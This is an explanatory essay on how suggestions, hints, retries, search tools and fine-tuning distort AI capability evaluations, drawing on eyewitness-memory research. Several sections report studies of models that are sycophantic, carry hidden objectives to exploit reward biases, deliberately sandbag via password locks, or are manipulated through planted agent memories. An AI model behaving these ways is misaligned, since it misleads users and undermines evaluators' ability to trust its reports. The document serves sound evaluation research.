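Repeating an interview is not necessarily harmful. Almeida and colleagues questioned the same children two weeks after the event and again after two months, and their accounts were as accurate the second time. But it can be harmful to repeat a suggestion. In *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports*, Leichtman and Ceci (1995) arranged for a stranger called Sam Stone to visit nursery-school classes briefly and do nothing unusual. Before the visit, some children heard stories about how clumsy he was. Afterwards, in several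 interviews over ten weeks, interviewers asked them questions implying that he had ripped a book and dirtied a teddy bear.

A new interviewer then asked what had happened. Of the three- and four-year-olds who had received both the stories and the suggestions, 72% said Sam Stone had damaged at least one of the two things, compared with 10% of those who had received neither. When the interviewer gently challenged them, 21% of the first group still insisted that they had seen him do it. But the challenge was itself a leading question, so some children who changed their answer may have been accepting a new suggestion rather than correcting a mistake.

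Giving people answer options also seems to make them report more false details. In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013) showed 120 students security-camera footage of a jewellery robbery, then gave each student false information about three details and none about three others. On a multiple-choice test, students gave an average of 0.61 more false answers about the first three details than about the others. In free recall, the difference was 0.30.

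The comparison does not show that free recall protects memory. People can leave details out of a free account, while a multiple-choice test has a question about each one. The students also always did the free recall first. But for an interviewer who wants few false statements, an omitted detail is usually better than a wrong one.

### When a user suggests an answer to a model

Language models also change their answers to fit a suggestion. Researchers call this *sycophancy* when the suggestion reflects what a user believes or seems to want. In the simplest experiment, researchers put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question to which B is the wrong answer, and count how often the model changes its answer.

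Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that counting how often a model switches to a suggested answer mixes up how strongly the suggestion pushed and how firmly the model held its own answer. They measure the two separately. The *gap* is the logarithm of the model's probability for its own answer minus the logarithm of its probability for the suggested one, and the *push* is how much the suggestion reduces the gap. The model can switch only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

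Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to the correct answer, C, and 10% to B. The gap between their log-probabilities is ln 8, or about 2.1. If suggesting B narrows this gap by 1, C is still about three times as likely as B, so the answer stays the same. On another question, the model assigns 50% to C and 30% to B, a gap of about 0.5, and the same shift changes its answer to B. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would conclude that the suggestion affected the model only on the second question, although it shifted the gap by the same amount on both.

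The gap helps separate a model that adopts a suggestion because it has little information from one that abandons a fact it knows. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into five groups by the size of the gap and compared suggestions within each group. They also tried a sentence that named an option without recommending it ("One of the listed options is B"), because merely mentioning an option might make a model more likely to choose it.

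They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at different stages of training. A *base model* has only learned to continue text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Every base model already shifted towards claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than one from an unreliable source. That could be sensible, since a model with no information about a question should probably take a professor's word for it.

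When the user instead objected after the model had answered, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, regardless of how firmly it had held them. When the objection also named another option, most post-trained models gave up firm answers nearly as often as shaky ones. An evaluator therefore learns very little about whether a model knew the answer from seeing it give way to such an objection.

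Asking "Are you sure?" can also raise a model's score. Suppose a model has no information about a set of four-option questions and guesses 25% correctly. The evaluator asks "Are you sure?" only after wrong answers, and each time the model picks one of the other three options at random. A third of the remaining 75% are now right, so the score is 50%. Another round of challenges brings it to 75% if the model never returns to an option it has already tried. The entire gain comes from the evaluator's challenges, which reveal which answers were wrong. Asking "Are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong, removes this information.

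Small changes in wording affect models' answers, as they did those of Loftus and Palmer's students. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on personal decisions such as what to name a cat. Changing "Luna is the better choice, right?" to "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" raised agreement by 27 points on average. The increase may partly reflect a difference in meaning, since either name might be the better choice. But agreement still rose by 21 points when the user wrote "I should go with Luna" with the same two endings, which makes that explanation less important.

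Many newer models agreed less with a "right?" question than with a plain one. The same models generally agreed more when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", although "I've settled on Luna" reveals the user's preference just as clearly as "right?" does. That sentence raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. A model that passes a test with one kind of leading question may therefore fail with another. Because there is no correct name for a cat, Parikh's results do not show how often these models would abandon a correct answer to a factual question.

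### Suggestions about things a model does not know

Models are more open to suggestion when they know less, as people are when their memories have faded. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, first asked models multiple-choice questions to find out which facts they knew, then showed the models passages containing false claims and asked whether each was misinformation. Qwen2.5-72B identified 57% of the passages that contradicted a single fact it knew and 44% of those that contradicted a single fact it didn't know. The figures for GPT-4o were 91% and 88%.

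Every passage in this comparison was false, so a model that called everything misinformation would have scored 100%. GPT-4o's high scores could come partly from a tendency to say yes, so they are not good evidence that it knew the facts. The difference in scores between known and unknown facts is more informative because it compares a model with itself. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

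Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a model's answers about rival claims to correct for suggestibility. Suppose a model says it is 60% confident that an actor was born in 1980. The evaluator then asks about 1985 and 1990, each in a separate conversation, and the model says 60% both times. The total is 180%, but it should not exceed 100% because the actor was born in only one year. Dividing each figure by the total gives 33%, which shows that the model does not favor any of the three years. If it had been 60% confident in 1980 and 5% confident in each of the others, the total would be below 100% and the evaluator would keep the 60%.

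The method assumes that the model is about equally suggestible for each date. It also needs plausible alternatives, because a model may reject an implausible date without knowing the right one. On Wang and Stengel-Eskin's trivia questions, the total tended to be higher when the model's answer was wrong, as one would expect if models are more suggestible when they don't know the answer.

### The modified test for a model

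An evaluator can give McCloskey and Zaragoza's test to a model. Suppose the model gets 80% of 1,000 two-option questions right, which means it knows 60% of the answers after correcting for guesses. The evaluator then adds a sentence before each question recommending the wrong option, and the score falls to 50%. Finally, the evaluator keeps that sentence unchanged but replaces the option it recommends with a new wrong one in the answer choices.

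If the score returns to 80%, the model could still use its knowledge. It had been deferring to the user on facts it knew, adopting suggestions about facts it did not know, or both. If the score reaches only 70%, the model can use knowledge of just 40% of the answers while the suggestion is in the prompt. It still has the other facts, since a prompt does not alter its parameters, but the suggestion interferes with its use of them.

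Evaluators who can see the model's probabilities may not need to remove an option. Suppose a model gives C, the right answer, 60%, B 20%, and A and D 10% each. After the user suggests B, B's probability rises to 50%, so the model answers B. If C falls to 37.5% and A and D to 6.25% each, C is still six times as likely as A or D, and the model can distinguish the right answer from those two as well as before. If C falls to 20% while A and D rise to 15% each, the model has lost much of that ability.

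Published runs of the modified test on language models are hard to find. Yao and colleagues kept the suggested option in the list, and their gap and push measures compare it only with the model's own answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) covers the related subject of how context and wording affect which facts a model can produce.

The modified test works only when the suggestion is wrong, because an evaluator cannot remove the right answer and still see whether the model chooses it. When an evaluator may have hinted at the right answer, a false-target control is more useful. The evaluator uses the same words to recommend the right option in one conversation and an equally plausible wrong one in another. Suppose the model accepts 90% of the right suggestions and 70% of the wrong ones. A model without the knowledge should accept both at the same rate, so the evidence of knowledge is the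 20-point difference rather than the 90%. Yao and colleagues included this comparison in their experiment, running each recommendation with both the correct option and a wrong one.

### Asking a model what it is hiding

Leading questions are especially risky when they ask a model about itself, because evaluators often cannot check the answer independently. For example, a safety team might ask whether a model has goals that it conceals from users. If the model says yes, it may have such goals, or the question may have suggested the answer.

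Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model with no hidden goal. It said yes when they asked whether it had a "hidden objective" but no when they asked about a "secret objective". In all, it made four false confessions. They also put the same questions to a version that other researchers had trained to have a real hidden objective, which was to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers.

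The trained model gave three correct confessions. It admitted having a hidden objective, having a goal it was not meant to disclose, and being willing to exploit a new bias if someone told it about one. The ordinary model also made the first two confessions, so of the three, only the third counts as evidence. The trained model also falsely confessed to a secret objective to take over the world, which the ordinary model denied. On the questions where only the trained model said yes, it was therefore right once and wrong once.

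Some models are much less prone to false confessions than others. Cooney and colleagues asked several models 11 questions about *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Llama 3.3 70B made three false confessions and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B made six, while Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's open models made none. On 160 questions about four other hidden behaviours, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 31 times and Qwen3.5-27B once. An evaluator who assumes that one model's false-confession rate applies to another could be badly wrong.

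Instructions can produce false confessions even when the question is open. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that a model with no implanted goal often invents one when instructed not to deny having goals. Such an instruction may help get a secret out of a model that has one, but the evaluator also has to try it on a control model with no secret to learn how often it produces false confessions.

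Questions about a model's earlier thoughts can also suggest their own answers. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a guessing game in which a model is supposed to choose a secret and answer questions about it. At various points, researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy what the secret was. The answers changed as the game went on, which the researchers took to mean that the model's belief about its secret was changing. But the model may never have chosen a secret. The question assumes that it did, just as Loftus's question assumed there was a barn, so the model may be naming whatever best fits the conversation at that moment.

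### A witness that evaluators can copy

Loftus and Palmer needed a separate group of students for each verb, because once a student had read "smashed", the researchers could not find out what that student would have said after reading "hit". They had to compare group averages and could not tell which of the students who reported broken glass would have reported it anyway.

Evaluators can test whether a question's wording affects a model's answer by starting a new conversation, changing one word and asking again, since the model will have no memory of the first attempt. This makes it easy to find contradictory answers to questions about a "hidden" and a "secret" objective. A person who had just answered the first question would probably notice the similarity and answer the second consistently. Evaluators can also make three copies of a long conversation and end one with an open question, one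 with a leading question and one with a leading question that suggests something false. If the model's output varies at random, they can repeat each version until the difference is clear.

The new conversation must also carry nothing over from earlier ones. Many AI agents store notes from past conversations and look them up later. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, planted false information in an agent's stored memory and then asked it ordinary multiple-choice questions. The false information changed 82 of 1,064 answers (about 8%), and most of the largest shifts were in the weakest of the four models tested. That count includes every changed answer, whether or not the new answer matched the planted falsehood. Even so, if an evaluator resets the conversation but leaves the notes in place, an earlier suggestion may still influence the answers.

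Copies of a model also do not corroborate one another. Ten copies that give the same answer to a leading question may all be responding to the same word in it, whereas agreement among ten witnesses who have not spoken to each other is strong evidence. Agreement across differently worded questions is better evidence, but only if the wordings do not all suggest the same answer.

Finding a neutral wording to use as a baseline is also harder than it seems. Parikh tried three plain questions about the same decisions. Models agreed 31% of the time when the question named both options, 48% when it named one and asked whether it was better, and 71% when it asked whether to go with that option. The same leading question can therefore appear to raise or lower agreement, depending on which plain question the evaluator chose as the baseline. Evaluators can avoid this choice by comparing a right suggestion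 with a wrong one in otherwise identical words.

Loftus knew exactly what was on the film. Nobody has a comparable record of everything a language model learned, and its training text may have contained the same false claim many times. Resetting a model removes only what the evaluator suggested, so any suggestion from the training data remains.

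## Examples, hints, retries and tools

In a capability test, the model often gets help from the test setup as well as from the wording of the question. The evaluator may show it some solved problems, suggest a first step, let it try again after a failure or give it a web browser. Much of this is reasonable, since people who use models have examples and browsers too. But each kind of help can also supply the answer, and each needs its own check.

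### Solved examples in the prompt

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The prompt might contain 16 reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for the model to label. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. Scores are usually higher with the examples than without them, either because the examples taught the model to judge reviews or because they showed it which two words to choose between.

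In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) separated these explanations by labelling the examples at random, so the labels contained no information about which reviews were favourable. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels generally lowered scores by no more than five percentage points compared with correct ones, and most of the gain over a prompt with no examples remained. A model can't learn to judge reviews from random labels, so the ability must have come mostly from the model.

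Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way. The examples seem to have worked a little like Tulving and Pearlstone's category names, by narrowing the kind of answer to produce.

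Later experiments found that the labels matter more than this suggests. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen et al., 2023) found that random labels usually made models significantly worse, at least on tasks where they had been doing better than guessing. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels instead, so that every favourable review in the prompt was labelled "negative". In this false-target control, a model that ignores the labels will keep its score, and one that follows them will score well below 50%. Small models' scores hardly changed, but the score of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

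On questions with two possible answers, a score of 22.5% means that the model gave the reversed answer 77.5% of the time. It could hardly do that without telling the two kinds of text apart, so the low score doesn't show that the labels had been supplying the answers. The model sorted the texts itself and used the examples to determine which word went with each kind.

Examples can supply the rule as well. Wei and colleagues also gave models a task in which a weighted sum of a list of numbers determines whether the list's label is "Foo" or "Bar". Models could not have learned the researchers' choice of weights in training, but large models still did better than chance, so they must have worked out something about the rule from the prompt.

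How far a model follows its examples also depends on its training. When every label in the examples was reversed, the accuracy of one version of Google's PaLM fell to 31%, while the versions with extra training to follow instructions never fell below chance. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) confirmed that larger models are more easily swayed by their examples. Yet *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that a model given only examples in its prompt still "struggles severely" with reversed labels. An evaluator who wants to know what the examples contributed therefore has to run the reversed-label test on the model being evaluated.

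### Worked solutions and demonstrations

Examples in mathematics tests usually include the working, so they could teach a method. But *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) traced much of their benefit on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to how replies were graded. Common grading programs took the last number in a reply as the answer, although models were instructed to put the answer in a box. If a model puts 18 in the box and then adds that this is nine eggs at $2 each, the program takes 2 as the answer and marks the reply wrong.

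The worked examples ended with "So the answer is" and a number, and the grader scored answers properly when models copied this pattern. The examples still helped when the researchers replaced the questions and working with "xxx" but kept that last phrase. When they changed the grader to read the boxed answer, models did best without examples, so the earlier scores had understated the knowledge that the models were already showing.

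With the corrected grader, worked examples still significantly improved the reasoning of older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. The same eight examples can therefore supply part of the method to one model and only an output format to another.

In robotics, the example may be a demonstration of the task. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 83.4% of attempts across 50 tasks, after one demonstration of each task and some rehearsal in a simulator. The best system trained specifically for the tasks had 50 demonstrations of each and succeeded in 61.7%. GPT-6.1-Sol did about as well under randomised conditions (83.2%) as under the original ones (83.6%), so it was probably not just replaying the demonstrated movements. It could still have taken the plan from the demonstration. Testing it with no demonstration, and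 with a demonstration of a different task, would indicate how much of the plan the model supplied.

### Choosing the prompt by its score

Evaluators often try several prompts and report the one that worked best. Suppose a model is guessing on 50 true-or-false questions, and an evaluator tries 100 prompts, each of which leads to a different set of guesses. A typical prompt gets 25 right. The best of the hundred will get about 34, or 68%, although none of the prompts contains an answer. The answers got in through the evaluator's choice, because the evaluator used the answer key to pick the winner. (The amount of information that such a choice supplies can be counted in bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice between equally likely alternatives.)

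Evaluators usually guard against this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on *held-out items*, which are test items that neither appear in the elicitation data nor can be inferred from it. On 50 such questions, the winning prompt would get only about 25 right. If there are too few questions to hold any out, the evaluator can scramble the answer key and repeat the whole search. If that search also finds a prompt that scores 68%, the original 68% is not evidence of what the model knows.

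Testing a prompt on held-out items does not reveal how many labelled examples were used to choose it. Around 2020, researchers were reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples. Perez and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that earlier work had often used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. Such a prompt may work well on new questions, but it is misleading to claim that a handful of examples was enough.

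Perez and colleagues therefore chose prompts using only the few examples given to the model. One method, cross-validation, hid some of the examples and measured how well the model predicted their labels from the rest. The other favoured prompts that made the labels easiest to predict one after another. Both did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random, and much worse than choosing with the extra examples. When Perez and colleagues chose the training settings of a method called ADAPET under the same restriction, its performance dropped by 2–10% across eight tasks.

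The models in that study are long out of date, but the distinction still matters. To find out whether a model has a dangerous capability, an evaluator should search hard for a good prompt, because a determined user would, and then check the result on held-out items. An evaluator who claims that the model needed only five examples also has to count the examples used to find the prompt.

### Hints for single steps

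In a long task, failing one step can prevent a model from showing whether it could do the later ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so its seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

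These attempts do not show whether the models could have done the steps they never reached. To find out, an evaluator can give the model the result of the step where it is stuck and let it continue. Suppose a model can do every step of a ten-step task except the fourth. It always scores zero unaided, but it finishes every time when given the fourth step's result as a hint. The unaided score misses its ability to do the other nine steps, while the score with the hint makes it look capable of a task it cannot do alone. Both scores are useful, since a user who knows the fourth step would get the whole task done, but a report has to keep them separate.

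Hints can also supply more than the step they are meant for. An evaluator might break a hacking task into questions such as "Which file contains the administrator's password?" The model still has to find the file, but the question reveals that a file contains the password and that finding it is the way forward. The question presupposes this, as Loftus's question presupposed a barn, and the model might not have worked it out alone. If planning the attack is the hard part, a list of such questions supplies most of the solution.

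One way to check whether a model relied on hints is to give the same hints to a weaker model. If the weaker model also finishes the task, the hints probably supplied most of what was needed. Another check is to give a false hint in the same form, such as a question that assumes the password is in a file that doesn't contain it. A model that understands the network should notice that the file is useless and look elsewhere, while one that depends on the hints will get stuck.

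Human steering raises the same problem in mathematics. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards holds for the first 40 values but fails at n = 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. The prompt "prove or disprove this" leaves all the work to the model. "Find a counterexample" reveals that the claim is false, so the model won't spend time trying to prove it. "Try n = 40" leaves only arithmetic. All three prompts can lead to the same correct disproof, and a reader who sees only the disproof cannot tell which prompt was used.

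A mathematician using a model for research usually does not know the answer, and so cannot give it away. But if they read each draft, drop the dead ends and ask the model to pursue the promising idea, they are contributing judgement throughout. Publishing the prompts, including those from failed conversations, lets others see how much judgement they contributed. A more direct test is to give only the problem statement to a fresh copy of the model several times, with no access to the published solution, and count how often it succeeds.

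### Retries, and who knows when to stop

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that guesses on a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right. The chance that ten guesses are all wrong is 0.75^10, or 5.6%, so the chance that at least one is right is 94%.

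| Chance of success in one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The guesser benefits from its ten attempts only if something picks out the correct one. Otherwise, it has produced several different letters with no indication of which is correct. So when a score rises with retries, the evaluator has to ask what selected the correct answer and whether that would be available outside the test.

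Some attempts can be checked without already knowing the answer. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, works just as well on a theorem that nobody has proved before. A programmer can run code to see whether it crashes, and an intruder can usually tell whether a door has opened. If a check like these picks out one success from a thousand attempts, the model and the checker together have a real capability, but that is a poor reason to say that the model knew the answer.

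An answer key exists only where someone has already solved the problem. A person who wants to know when Johnson's *Dictionary* appeared cannot use a list of ten years that merely includes the right one. If a test lets a model keep guessing until it reaches the right year, the evaluator has used the key to choose among the guesses.

In coding evaluations, it can be hard to separate what a model knows from what the procedure supplied. Suppose a model has to fix a bug, and the grader uses tests that the developers wrote after fixing it. If the model can run those tests after each attempt, it gets feedback from people who knew the solution. With only the tests that existed when the bug was reported, it has the information a programmer would have had at the time.

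Retries can still be useful without a checker. The evaluator can collect many answers to each question, shuffling the options each time, and grade only the most common one. A guesser with no preference among four options will score 25% however many times it tries. But if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, its score will approach 100% with more attempts, because repetition brings out a preference the model already had.

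The average score after one attempt does not show how much retries will help. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that guesses every answer and a model that knows a quarter of the answers but always gets the rest wrong would both score about 25%. If each question counts as correct when any of ten attempts matches the answer key, the guesser scores about 94%, while the other model still scores 25%. Because guessing alone produces a steep rise, evaluators should compare any improvement with that of a guesser allowed the same number of attempts.

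Failed attempts may also have fewer consequences in a test than in the real world. If Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts mean a 30% chance each time, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. But the AI Security Institute noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert defenders, who could make the next four harder.

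### Answers left lying around

A model with tools can look up an answer that isn't in the prompt. Many test questions are public, often with their answers, so a model that searches the web during the test may find them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides such leaks into three levels. In the mildest, the search results contain web addresses that reveal the test's name or the question's number. In the next, the question's context leaks, which can narrow the search considerably. In the worst, the model retrieves a page with both the question and its answer, and only has to copy the answer.

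Turning off the search tool stops the leak but also takes away a tool that real users have, so the score may be too low. Blocking only the pages that contain the test is better. Evaluators should also read the search logs, since copies of popular tests turn up in unexpected places. In a closed collection of pages, they can run a false-target control by planting a copy of the question with a plausible wrong answer. If the model repeats that answer, it was reading it off the page.

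Code repositories have a similar weakness. A repository normally stores every past version of a program, and many coding evaluations use real bugs that the developers have already fixed. The evaluator restores the version from before the fix and asks the model to repair it. If the repository's history still contains the later versions, the model can look up the fix with one command and pass every test with the developers' own solution. The evaluator can prevent this by deleting the later history beforehand. If the evaluation has already been run, the evaluator can search the record of the model's commands for any that read the history, then repeat those problems with the history removed.

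### A head start on the hardest network

Evaluators can also give help by accident. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described the institute's hardest cyber range (a simulated network for a model to attack) to date. The designers had planted a weak route for models to find in another range, The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. A model therefore had to discover flaws that the institute did not know about, and there was no intended solution for the test to leak.

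GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours. Retries cannot explain that model's result, since it succeeded in every run. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the results are little evidence of what the public version will agree to do.

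A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they had no login credentials but started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold in the network.

The result is strong evidence that the models can get from a foothold to full control of a hardened network. If the claim is instead that they can break into such a network from outside, the extra access supplied part of the result, because a model that could never have got in would have started in the same place. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures show that the access was not enough by itself. It is an imperfect control, though, because the institute acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

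The institute concluded that the results still support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models. One of OpenAI's criteria is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The error weakens the evidence for the "end-to-end" part, because the models may not have had to break in. It weakens the evidence for the rest much less, since they still had to find and exploit flaws that nobody had planted. Attacks in the institute's earlier ranges also began at the point of initial access, so starting inside does not by itself make Zero Energy easier than those ranges.

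The institute also called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for the models' abilities after they had a foothold but not for their ability to get one. The next version of the range will test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

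## Fine-tuning: revealing a capability or teaching it

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. Training on a few solved problems can overcome a habit of refusing, a tendency to underperform or a failure to understand what the evaluator wants, so it is the strongest way to uncover a capability that a model has but doesn't show. But models acquire their capabilities through training, so fine-tuning can also add new ones.

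Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of chemistry problems. An evaluator trains it on 500 solved problems, and it then solves 60% of a new set. The model may have been able to do the chemistry all along, or it may have learned it from the 500 solutions. The scores would be the same either way. Testing on new problems, which protects against a lucky choice of prompt, can't distinguish these cases, because a model that has just learned the chemistry can solve new problems too.

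For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning revealed the capability or taught it. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run the same training, so the 60% is the figure to worry about. But if users can only send prompts, the developer needs to know what the model could do before the training.

### Capabilities hidden on purpose

Researchers can get round the problem by hiding a capability themselves, since they then know that it is there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In programming, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated a 1-billion-parameter one. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model on correct solutions, without using the password,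 and measured how much of the hidden performance came back, with the model's password score as the ceiling.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter shows much less about the desired behaviour than a full solution. Fine-tuning on one subject also tended to recover performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

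One solved problem cannot teach a model to program, so the capability must have been there already. The experiment also allows a rough comparison with a model that lacked it. The researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter model on the strong model's answers to about a tenth of the problems (nearly 400 in programming) before using it as the model to imitate. It still programmed much worse than the locked model did after one or a few examples. The comparison would be fairer if the two models were the same size and differed only in whether they had learned to program.

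Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on the weak model's poor answers. This slightly raised scores on two of the four main tasks, although the models should have learned little from such answers. Apparently, any training slightly weakens some locks. The effect was small compared with that of training on good solutions, but evaluators need to run this check to know that.

When nobody can write good solutions, for example because the model's hidden ability exceeds the testers', the evaluator can use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts problems, a program or person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, where the locked model occasionally succeeded. It worked much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated one that solved almost nothing, because it had too few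 successes to reward. Training on solutions from a mediocre model also did not recover all of the locked models' hidden performance. Failing to elicit a capability in these ways is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

The locks may also have been unusually easy to open, since the researchers had added them to models that were already capable. In a toy task, locks that had been part of a small model's training from the start took two to four times as many examples to open as locks added later. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a tougher lock using circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both the old and new kinds of lock, but *steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, did not.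 On programming tasks, only fine-tuning opened the tougher lock.

Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever possible, which is good advice for someone who wants to avoid missing a capability. But they could credit every gain to elicitation because they had hidden the capability themselves. An evaluator with an ordinary model cannot do this, because fine-tuning may have taught the model the capability.

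The number of training examples is some evidence of whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or taught it, but their content matters too. A gain from five examples is more likely to be elicitation than a gain from 5,000. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on school mathematics. Its answers were in the right format after about 100 examples, but its reasoning kept improving as they added thousands more. After 1,000 mathematics examples the model solved 46.5% of the test problems, compared with 14.7% after 1,000 general examples of good chatbot answers.

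Improvement that continues over many examples suggests that fine-tuning is teaching the capability, but revealing a well-hidden capability could produce a similar curve. The password-locked models needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples even though they already had the capability. The number of examples helps distinguish teaching from revealing only when the evaluator knows how many a similar model without the capability would need.

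### Training on some facts and testing on others

Facts allow a cleaner test than skills, because one fact often can't be inferred from another. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this to study *unlearning*, in which a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. After unlearning, the model fails questions on the subject. The knowledge may be gone, or it may still be available but no longer accessible, like the words that Tulving and Pearlstone's pupils could not produce without category names.

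The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus studied the same question in the 1880s, with himself as the only subject. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how long he took to relearn them. If a list took 20 minutes the first time and 12 minutes the second, the *savings* were 8/20, or 40%. Savings can reveal a memory even when the person can't recall any of the list.

Some unlearning researchers similarly measure relearning time by retraining the model on the removed facts and counting the steps until it answers questions about them correctly again. Ebbinghaus could compare his relearning time with the time he first took to learn the list. As Deeb and Roger point out, researchers have no reliable baseline of this kind for a language model, so they cannot tell whether 50 steps is fast or slow. Some unlearning methods also deliberately slow further training, which could make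 retained knowledge look erased. The retrained model's correct answers aren't evidence of retained knowledge either, because the retraining supplied them.

Deeb and Roger avoid this by never training on the facts they test:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of 785 events in the 20th century.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all of them and confirm that the model now does worse.
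3. They divide the facts at random into five groups of 157 and train the model on four of the groups, or 628 facts.
4. They test it on the fifth group.

If the model can now say when the World Health Organization was founded after training on the dates of 628 other events, the founding date must still have been in its parameters, because it can't be learned from the other dates. The training only made the model give dates again.

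The idea has an exact form. Let Y be the right answer to a question, say 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the model's parameters after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the parameters should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the other year had been correct. Accuracy well above chance on the fifth group shows that I is greater than zero.

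Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: training the model away from the facts, disturbing its activations on the relevant subjects, and training it on wrong answers. They used historical dates, general exam questions and questions about hazardous knowledge. In every case, retraining on four of the five groups of questions restored accuracy on the fifth to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same training. Most of the knowledge was therefore still in the model after unlearning, though inaccessible.

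This percentage includes lucky guesses. If the original model gets 80% of four-option questions right and the unlearned model gets 70.4% after retraining, the recovery is 88%. Correcting for guessing lowers the scores to about 73% and 61%, and the recovery to about 83%, which is still most of the original performance.

The method depends on the training facts revealing nothing about the test facts. Deeb and Roger checked this with a control model. They invented people with random years of birth, whom an ordinary Llama 3 could not have encountered, and trained the model on four groups of them. Its best score on the fifth group was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference may be luck, because a guesser's score on 157 questions typically varies by about 3.5 points, and the researchers reported the best of several training settings.

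They also checked that the method could detect knowledge that was known to be there. The researchers taught a model the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of the layers it uses to process text in sequence, until it got 98% right. Then they applied unlearning to the second half only, so the first half still held what it had learned. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

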